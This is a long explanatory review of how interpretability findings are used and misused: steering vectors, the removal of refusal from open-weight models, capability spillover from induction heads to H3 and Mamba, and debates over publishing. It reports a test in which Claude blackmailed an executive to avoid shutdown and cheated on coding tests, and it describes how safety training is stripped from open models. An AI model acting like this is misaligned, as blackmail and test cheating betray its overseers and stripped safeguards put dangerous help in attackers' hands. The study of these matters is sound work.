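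Adding these vectors to two open-weight models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, produced the corresponding traits, and subtracting them weakened the traits. Fine-tuning on some data made the models more evil or more sycophantic. The further fine-tuning moved the activations along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model showed that trait (correlations between 0.76 and 0.97).

Subtracting the vector after such training reduced the unwanted trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Adding the vector during training worked better. If the evil vector is already present, the weights don't have to change much to fit data that encourages evil answers. When the researchers then removed the vector, the model showed less of the trait than after normal training and kept more of its general ability.

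Prompting doesn't obviously match this use, which came from treating the vector as a measurable property of the model. But the vector itself came from prompting the model to display the trait, so anyone who has a model's weights and can get it to act badly on request can also calculate a vector for making it do so without a request.

Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, could make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers investigated this effect by training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and looking for features that became more active after such fine-tuning.

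One feature stood out, which the researchers named "toxic persona" because it responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned. The experiment supports the feature's label, since the researchers found the feature by its change in activity and then confirmed its effect by intervening. Another effective repair was further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, which restored good behaviour without requiring an autoencoder.

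In April 2026, Anthropic reported vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes one of the tests. The model worked as an email assistant and learned from company messages that the chief technology officer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In 22 per cent of runs, it blackmailed him. Turning up the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and turning up the "calm" vector lowered it.

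The vectors had similar effects on programming. Researchers gave the model coding problems with impossible requirements, so it could pass the tests only by cheating. Steering towards desperation increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning looked composed, so someone reading only the text would have missed what was driving the behaviour.

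The effects did not always increase with steering strength. Moderate amplification of an "angry" vector also increased blackmail, but when researchers amplified it further, the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate might count that as an improvement.

Anthropic ran the blackmail test on an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, so the finding's immediate use is in a warning system that detects a jump in desperation before the model acts on it.

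### Causal influence without an explanation

All of these vectors change behaviour, which is good evidence that they have a causal effect but weaker evidence that their labels are right. Calling a vector "desperation" or "formality" usually assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions. Under this hypothesis, adding more of a vector should give more of the concept, and adding two vectors should combine their concepts.

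Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both expectations. He trained a single vector that steers common language models towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. In the email example, this would be like α = 1 producing a formal letter and α = 2 producing a recipe. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together.

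Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors like these, so his results don't show that a difference of averages or an autoencoder feature behaves as oddly. He also accepts that adding vectors works well in practice. But his examples show that a successful test at one strength doesn't establish what a vector means, so developers have reason to test every strength and combination that will be used. Patching has a related problem, called the subspace illusion, in which a patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

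Researchers can also find effective interventions without a hypothesis. The *Neuron Persona Library* records a model's replies to "Who are you?" as each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9 per cent, the model claimed to be a person or something else other than an AI. Someone who wanted to give the model a new identity could pick a neuron from the list without knowing how the model represents identity. If a model's weights can be downloaded, an exhaustive search like this can replace much of the understanding otherwise needed to change its behaviour.

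Conversely, researchers sometimes understand a mechanism but can't control it by adding a fixed vector. For example, the network that adds numbers on a circle stores them as angles, so no fixed vector adds one to every answer. With the numbers 0 to 4 spaced 72° apart, the answer 2 is at (−0.81, 0.59) and the answer 3 is at (−0.81, −0.59), so adding (0, −1.18) turns 2 into 3. But adding the same vector to the answer 0, at (1, 0), gives (1, −1.18), which is closest in angle to 4, not 1.

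A person who knew this would rotate the point by 72° rather than add a vector to it, and the same rotation works for all five answers. The explanation is useful because it identifies the right kind of intervention. A person who only had examples of each answer could still calculate the difference between the averages for any pair of answers, but might need a separate vector for each change.

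## Observed removal of safety training from openly released models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harms. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that in many open-weight chat models, this refusal depends on a simple internal structure that someone with the weights can disable. The altered model answers harmful requests and usually keeps most of its other abilities. This is the best-documented case of people using an interpretability finding to do something developers try to prevent.

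Refusal is easier to remove than the stored facts that researchers have tried to delete, because a single tendency to refuse covers a huge range of requests. But it is harder to remove from some models than others. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that disabling one layer's contribution nearly ends refusal in some models and only weakens it in those that spread refusal over many layers.

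### Counts of altered models

Most published counts of models with their safety training removed come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. The most detailed is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched the site for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese and found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages holding the files for a model or dataset). They had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the candidates, with no check by hand, and discarded 30 per cent as false matches. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, had earlier counted them among more than 700,000 models.

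Journalists published further figures in 2026. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times in May, quotes the developer of a tool that automates the alteration. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News the same month, gives the number of models that Hugging Face lists as altered by this method. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a CBS News report from October, gives a much broader count by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit.

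| Source | Date or period | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Models without safeguards, however altered | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, according to its author | Over 3,500 |
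| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed under this method | Over 6,000 |
| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertising models without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The last is so much larger partly because it includes any model advertised as lacking safeguards, however its maker altered it. Still, the number has grown. Hugging Face listed about 600 models under this method in 2024 and about ten times as many in May 2026.

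Download counts are harder to interpret. The tool's author claims 13 million downloads of models made with it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 for each altered model, which implies about 179 million in total. But the tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14 per cent of that total, and a typical altered model probably has far fewer downloads than the average. One person can also download the same file many times.

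### What altered models will answer

In the May investigation, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then discussed subjects the original had refused to discuss. The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, also got altered models to answer prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

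Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI later tested a larger set of 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of all of them, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). They were testing resistance to tampering in general, so the result isn't specific to the refusal finding.

Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models, including some with their safeguards removed, on hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. It scored how consistently each model refused, out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. Every model with its safeguards removed failed the test, while unaltered open-weight models did about as well as closed ones.

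That benchmark measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether the user could act on it. An earlier pilot of 27 models did assess how useful the answers were. Adam Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search. Since 25 of the models still had their safeguards, much of this help was available without altering a model. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism and campaigns for tests like these, but the finding about unaltered models suggests that removing safeguards is less decisive, which isn't the conclusion that would most help his campaign.

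### How much the finding added

Removing safety training was already cheap before Arditi and colleagues published their finding about refusal. Hadley cites experiments from 2023 in which researchers removed a model's safety behaviour by training it further. In one, they used a single graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to roughly 1 per cent. People outside research were doing it too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the number of new altered models on Hugging Face grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, with the growth starting more than a year before the refusal finding.

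The finding therefore made an existing practice cheaper, easier and faster rather than enabling a new one. An attacker no longer has to pay for a training run, and free software now handles the technical work. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the job once required a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab and now requires internet access and a $400 laptop. He surely exaggerates the old difficulty, since people were already publishing many altered models, but he is right that the job has become easier.

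People now remove safeguards from new open models sooner after release. The tool's author told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. According to Tech Against Terrorism, altered versions of popular open-weight models now appear in less than three days.

Software that automated the finding seems to have strongly increased the number of altered models people released. The finding was public for about 17 months before the main tool appeared in November 2025, and using it during that time still required some knowledge of how transformers work. 10a Labs estimates that people released about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

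But people used the tool to make only 54 per cent of the new altered models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people using other methods were still producing about 155 a month, well above the earlier average of 89. Something else must have been raising production, perhaps growth in the supply of open models or in demand for altered ones. The tool's share also overstates its effect, because some of its users would presumably have altered models by further training instead.

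10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began before the tool came out, and 10a Labs links it to software that made altered models easier to install. For most users, easy installation mattered more than how a model's maker had removed the safeguards.

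A determined attacker with $200 and some experience therefore gained very little from the finding. Someone with neither gained more, but less than the tests suggest, because one skilled person can alter a model for everyone else to download, and such models were already available. The main effect of the finding was probably that altered versions now exist for more models and appear sooner after release.

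An attacker can also lie about their purpose instead of altering the model. In Hadley's pilot, models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent. Alteration is more reliable than lying, though these figures come from different groups of models.

Disabling refusal would have a further advantage over further training if it damaged the model less, but the evidence on damage is mixed. Muhamed and colleagues write that altered models often keep their capabilities, while Hadley warns that some perform measurably worse and behave quite differently from the originals. The counts of altered models can't settle this, because people publish damaged models as well as good ones.

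### Users and their purposes

Counts of models and downloads measure supply, but they don't show who runs a model, what they ask it, or whether anyone was harmed as a result. Altered models usually run on the user's own computer, so neither the developer nor the hosting site sees the conversations.

The available evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes people who said they used altered models to make pornography, a pro-ISIS chat room user who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended the removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use the models it studied. Hadley also counts more than 30 plots or attacks that used AI as an assistant, but that total covers AI tools in general, so it is not evidence about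 altered ones.

The absence of known cases is weak reassurance, because private use is hard to observe. But without known cases, the count of 29,000 repositories does not support an estimate of harm. Programs built on altered models provide slightly better evidence of purpose. 10a Labs classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest, including chatbots and document-processing software, as ambiguous, so it counted none as harmless. It judged the programs by their descriptions and design, and people may use them differently.

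People also claim legitimate uses for altered models. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, suggests police could use them to simulate attacks. The removal tool's author makes the political argument that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face adds that refusal can block useful work. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the request as an attack, and the company turned to Chinese open-weight models. This is a good example of a harmful refusal, though it doesn't show that the company needed an altered model.

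### Closed models and the official response

Outsiders can't disable refusal inside a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT because they don't have its weights. They can still try deceptive prompts, and Hadley cites a 2023 experiment that removed a commercial model's safety behaviour through paid further training on ten examples, which cost a few dollars. The company controlled that service and could withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

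How much this difference matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. NPR cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open models are less than a year behind. If so, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may appear within a year in an open one, whose refusals anyone can remove.

Google told the Financial Times that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, although a person close to the company said it withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because it has educational value. Hugging Face says it moderates continuously. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5 per cent of the altered models it identified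 carried a warning under the site's content policy.

Taking down an original altered model achieves little once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but three accounts had made 52 per cent of all the copies. A site would therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing more than a thousand people who alter models, most of whom have published only one.

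NCITE demonstrated altered models to members of the US House of Representatives in late April 2026. One member, Andy Ogles, called it frightening how readily available the software was. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, including a classified test of cyber abilities. Hadley complains that it ignores terrorism. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a proposed US law that would provide for monitoring terrorist threats but impose no duties on developers. GNET also says that the EU's AI Office has real enforcement powers, but that its remit does not include terrorism as a specific AI risk.

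Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make refusal harder to remove and wants public sites to ban altered models. Jernite replied that some of its recommendations are incompatible with open research. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July letter in which more than 70 firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have.

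### Defences built on the same finding

Knowing why refusal is fragile has also helped people protect it. Several earlier defences train a model to keep refusing while its internals are under attack. They can work well, but developers have to repeat the training for every new model.

In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a defence that needs less computation than earlier ones. It plants a strong false signal in the model, so that an attacker searching for the refusal structure finds and disables the decoy. One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics card. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defence cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85 to 1.8 per cent, and the success rate of an automated tool from 88.7 to 18 per cent. Attackers who kept searching after the first attempt succeeded up to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per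 cent against the best of the older defences.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a small open model, with about a billion weights, to find the cause of the weakness. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words. If a thousand examples all start with "I'm sorry, but I can't", each changes the model's weights in much the same way, and refusal ends up concentrated in one simple structure. Training on more varied openings spread refusal out and made it harder to remove. Developers could easily adopt this method if it also works in large models. *INSEP* (November 2026) proposes another defence that aims to make refusal inseparable from other signals inside the model.

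The Carnegie Mellon defence assumes that the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the model and doesn't train the model further. It therefore can't protect the many models that are already public, and it doesn't cover further training, which worked for under $200 in 2023. Kuo, Yadav and Smith reported in May 2026 that simple attacks defeat defences against further training. Even a perfect defence against disabling refusal would therefore only put attackers roughly back where they were before the finding.

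O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and OpenAI did the same for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this filtering has a drawback, since a model without knowledge of a danger may fail to detect when someone is using it for harm.

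## Case reports of interpretability findings that improved capabilities

Capability spillover occurs when interpretability research helps people build more capable models, which is different from misuse such as disabling refusal. The evidence for it is a handful of cases in which designers credited interpretability research. Designers may credit a finding because an improvement depended on it, because it suggested an idea or a test, or only because they had read about it.

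### Induction heads

The most discussed case starts with the induction head, the circuit that completes "Aunt" with "Sally" if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier. It relies on two attention heads, the units of an attention layer that copy information between words. The first head marks each word with the word before it, so "Sally" carries the mark "preceded by Aunt". When the model reads "Aunt" again, a head in a later layer looks for a word with that mark, finds "Sally" and makes it more likely to come next. The rule works for any pair of words, even random ones:

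[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that circuits called induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. The ability improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too.

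Olsson and colleagues found that switching off induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence somewhat. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance at predicting artificial sequences, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

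Olsson and colleagues presented their work as a contribution to safety. Within ten months, other researchers had used it to design a new architecture.

### H3 and the tests it was built to pass

Attention is expensive because it compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by keeping a memory x of fixed size, which it updates with each new input u:

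new x = A × old x + B × u

output = C × new x + D × u

where A, B, C and D are learned. These models were cheap to run on long texts but worse at language than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, investigated why, using two artificial tasks that Olsson and colleagues had connected with in-context learning. In the induction task, a model has to recall what followed a special symbol. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

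The table shows the percentage of correct answers from small two-layer networks. S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) were existing state space designs, and H3 is the layer Fu and colleagues then built.

| Design | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text. H3 adds both abilities by combining two memories with multiplication. One memory delays its input by a step, so the layer knows which token came just before. The other stores a value indefinitely. For a part of the layer that handles the key "a", the calculation on the example runs as follows:

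| Token read | Was the last token "a"? | Value in memory | Is this token "a"? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| … | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The layer carries out the induction head's rule without attention. It multiplies each token by the second column to control whether the token is stored, and multiplies the memory by the fourth column to control whether the memory is output.

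H3 also predicted real text better than GSS, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At about 125 million weights, GSS had a perplexity of 24.0, H3 21.0 and a transformer 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6.

Interpretability research clearly contributed to H3's design. It supplied a diagnosis and a target, and the designers built the layer to meet that target. But Fu and colleagues also describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older way of reducing the computation attention requires, and machine learning researchers had already used associative recall as a test for years.

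Their own results also suggest that the finding mattered less for the hybrid. A hybrid of GSS and attention had a perplexity of 19.8, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid, although GSS alone had done little better than guessing on the induction task. Two ordinary attention layers apparently supplied most of what GSS lacked, and adding them required no knowledge of induction heads.

### Hyena and the weakness of the tests

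Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* by replacing its memories with long filters, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is. They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and used harder versions of associative recall to choose between types of filter. At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20 per cent less training computation.

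The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a stronger statement from the Hyena researchers, that the work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of transformers. That sentence is not in the acknowledgements of the April 2023 draft. Even if it appears in another version, acknowledgements are generous by convention, and the fact that the researchers used the tasks to choose a design is better evidence of influence.

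Neither H3 nor Hyena matched attention in a later comparison. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data, with a stronger transformer design as the baseline. Several of the researchers had worked on H3 or Hyena, so they had no obvious reason to treat either unfairly. They separated out "recall" tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text but was rare in training. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million weights.

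| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

Recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for an average of 82 per cent of the gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights outperformed a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests because the tests were too easy. Each test text required only one recall, always at the same position and from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls over varying distances. Hyena's filters are the same for every text, so they cannot adjust to the distance between "Aunt Sally" and the next "Aunt". The research on induction heads had therefore identified the right ability, but the designers built their models to pass a simplified test of it.

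### Mamba and its descendants

After H3 and Hyena, the induction task also influenced Mamba, a state space model that selects what to remember based on its input. Gu and Dao (2023) write that they built on intuition from this task and from selective copying, which requires a model to remember some tokens and ignore the filler between them. Dao had co-led the work on H3, and Mamba's basic block combines H3's design with an MLP.

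A simplified memory shows why this helps:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new token

If g, the fraction of memory that each token overwrites, is always 0.5, less than a thousandth of what was in memory remains after ten more tokens. If g depends on the token, the model can set it near 1 for a name and near 0 for the filler that follows, which keeps the name in memory until it is needed. Gu and Dao report that a Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text up to five times as fast.

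Mamba layers are now part of large released models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes language models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which use only some of their weights for each token), with a few attention layers. The main benefit is that a Mamba-2 layer's memory stays the same size as the model writes, whereas attention stores more with every token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two more hybrids. Lahoti (2026) reports in *Mamba-3* that the new layer reaches about the same perplexity as Mamba-2 with half the memory.

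This is the strongest case of spillover, since the designers' own papers document each step of the influence from induction heads through H3 and Mamba to a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The finding inspired part of Mamba's design, but nothing in these papers shows that Mamba needed it. Selective copying, a variation on an older copying task, exposes the same weakness without any reference to induction heads. Gu and Dao also connect their mechanism with the gates of earlier recurrent networks, and much of Mamba's speed comes from an algorithm suited to modern graphics cards.

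### Attention sinks

Another case concerns a quirk of attention itself. An attention head gives each earlier token a score s and turns the scores into shares:

share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / sum of exp(s) over all tokens

An attention head divides its attention among tokens in shares that must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that language models put much of this unneeded attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. The finding explained why models broke down when software discarded the oldest tokens to save memory, and keeping the first few tokens solved the problem.

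Adding a constant to the softmax denominator also lets an attention head attend to nothing. If three tokens each score −5, the ordinary formula still gives each a third of the attention. With 1 added to the denominator, they get about 2 per cent in total. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, released in 2025, have a learned term of this kind in every head, which OpenAI compares to attention sinks.

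The finding's link to the memory fix is causal, because the fix consists of keeping the tokens that the finding identified. The link to GPT-OSS is weaker, since a comparison doesn't establish where the idea came from, and people had already proposed adding 1 to the sum. Xiao and colleagues looked at attention because they wanted models to run more efficiently on long texts, so this also isn't quite spillover from safety research.

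### Interventions on a model's internals

More recent work acts directly on a model's internals to change the results of training. In the persona vector experiments of 2025, adding an "evil" vector during fine-tuning helped prevent an unwanted trait with less loss of capability, but it did not make the model more capable than it was before fine-tuning. Editing a small Qwen model's weights to stop it from repeating itself did raise its maths score, though other researchers got similar gains without the same diagnosis.

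The effects in these experiments are clear but modest. Mamba has had a much larger effect on the industry, but nobody can say how much of it came from the interpretability finding.

### The claim that spillover is negligible

Some people in forum debates on AI safety have argued that interpretability research has almost no spillover into capabilities, and have asked for one major advance that it decisively influenced. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* accepts that designers have sometimes credited interpretability but says that no resulting advance has lasted as models grew. The commenter cites the "Bitter Lesson", the argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built structure. The post's author also thought that architectures like H3 were unlikely to become the state of the art.

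Arora and colleagues' results support this view of H3 and Hyena. The view fits Mamba less well, because Nvidia has used Mamba layers at a scale far beyond the models in these early papers. A defender could reasonably reply that Nvidia still needs some attention layers, that its use of Mamba doesn't show that the most capable models depend on it, and that the influence of induction heads was never decisive. These replies support only the weaker claim that nobody has shown a major advance to depend on interpretability research, which is still true. The claim that the research has had almost no influence on models people use is no longer convincing.

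Another commenter argues that interpretability's record on capabilities should be compared with its record on safety. This person thinks it has produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, while more papers have tried to use it for capabilities. Someone replies that counting immediate applications is the wrong measure, because much of the field aims at a general understanding of models. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to capabilities, which a general understanding might also take years to improve.

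### Why a few cases cannot settle the question

People noticed H3 because it was an improvement whose designers cited Anthropic's research. A fair estimate of spillover would take a sample of interpretability papers and track what came of each. Most probably led to no capability improvement. Some successes are also missing from the known cases, because companies that keep their architectures secret seldom explain what guided their design. The known cases could therefore make spillover look either more or less common than it is.

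The case reports also don't show whether the improvements would have happened without the interpretability findings. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence, because they found the recall problem by sorting models' errors by type of token, without examining any circuits. Their diagnosis was more accurate than the one behind H3, and it came a year later. They knew and cited the work on induction heads, so their diagnosis wasn't fully independent of interpretability research. But their method needed only the models' predictions, which suggests that designers of state space models would have found the weakness anyway, perhaps somewhat later.

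## Researchers' judgements on whether to publish

Researchers have to decide whether to publish a finding before anyone knows how others will use it. When Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022, they could not have known the work would influence the design of Mamba. The debate over publishing therefore consists mostly of expert opinion, much of it in blog posts and comment threads from 2022 and 2023. There seems to be no proper survey of what interpretability researchers think. The nearest thing is five opinions collected in April 2023 by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who both work on AI safety.

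### Keeping some insights private

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, supports interpretability research but argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that not all of it should stay public forever. If researchers come to understand AI systems well enough to make the leading ones significantly more capable, he wants them to share that understanding only within a network of people from different organisations who have promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

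His argument depends on a guess about timing. In 2023 he thought the field was not yet close to such insights and needed to grow, which secrecy would make harder. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements, and have to go private, before it finished its work. He admits he has no good solution, and says that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with research aimed directly at capabilities.

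The most persuasive reply came from a commenter who thought Soares was picturing a search for one big insight, which a small group could make in private. If progress comes from software tools instead, the commenter argued, secrecy would hold it back, because tools get good only when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, as happened with PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. But good tools also make misuse easier. The refusal finding led to far more altered models once somebody had built a convenient program around it.

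Another commenter worried that if only cautious researchers stop sharing, those who see no danger will carry on and may end up building the most advanced systems. Any voluntary restraint has this problem, and a private network doesn't solve it.

A third said that interpretability had no track record of improving either safety or capabilities. That was slightly too strong even in 2023, when H3 and Hyena were already counterexamples, and it is harder to defend now. Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the study of attention, including attention sinks, has led to many fundamental improvements. He counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, and a stricter definition would leave him with fewer examples. Potts wants researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Soares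 would keep some results of such methods private, so the two disagree about the field's goals as well as its record.

The record may also be a poor guide to the future. Developers have mostly improved their models by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked. One participant in the thread pointed out that these experiments get more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas they would once have found by trial and error.

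### Weighing alignment against capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan think the question of whether to publish has no general answer and depends on how much a result helps alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) compared with how much it could help capabilities. They think a result could help capabilities by containing an improvement, inspiring one, or giving developers a tool for finding out more quickly whether a change to a model has worked.

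They weigh this against some ordinary benefits of publishing. Newcomers can learn from the work, critics can find mistakes in it, and people in different places can build on each other's results. Researchers also need publications to get jobs and funding.

Some researchers suspect that the good and bad effects of interpretability research grow together, because a tool that shows what a model is doing is useful to anyone who wants to change the model. If so, interpretability may have led to few capability improvements by 2023 only because it was not yet very good. They also expect a few publications to account for most of the effect, good or bad. Someone who has published five minor results without causing harm has therefore learned little about whether publishing a major one would be safe.

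Hobbhahn and Chan propose matching the audience to the risk. A researcher would first show a risky result to a few trusted people and publish a harmless one widely. A specialist forum, a preprint and a conference paper fall in between, each reaching more readers than the last but a smaller share who care about safety. They rate the discovery of one more circuit as very low risk and methods that only detect something as fairly low. They worry most about basic insights that could change how people design or train networks. But researchers can't fully control who reads their work. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that the analysis of modular addition, which Chan had worked on, circulated widely among academics after a social media thread about it went viral.

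The five people consulted disagreed a good deal. One thought that publishing almost all interpretability work was clearly good and the risk hardly deserved attention. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, thought researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but that trying to trace indirect effects would paralyse them. He cared more about which projects researchers choose, since a project whose results would be harmful to publish was probably not the best use of their time. Stephen Casper similarly thought it was often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish.

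Another respondent wanted the field to have secure ways of sharing results before it needed them. He believed that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2, and that this much understanding would probably lead to massive capability improvements. Soares was the fifth respondent. Two researchers chose whom to ask, so the five responses can show the range of views in one community but not how common each view is.

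Readers then argued over whether anyone can advance safety without advancing capabilities. One said that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing interpretability research must help safety more in relative terms. Another replied that quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs, and that the theory of neural networks probably doesn't divide neatly into safety and capabilities either.

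One commenter thought Anthropic's early papers on transformer circuits had been harmful to publish, and cited Hyena. Nanda answered that the same papers had drawn many researchers into useful work. Both effects were real, but nobody has measured either well enough to compare them. A university lecturer added that his colleagues would publish something anyway, so persuading a few of them to switch from capabilities to interpretability would be an improvement even if some of their new work was dual-use. This is a good argument for recruiting academics, but it doesn't much help someone already working on safety decide what to publish.

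### The defender's advantage and the comparison with biosecurity

Hobbhahn had taken a more optimistic view a year earlier in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), where he argued that most interpretability research favours defenders, meaning people trying to make AI safe. The danger he had in mind was that the research would speed up progress in capabilities, not that criminals would use it.

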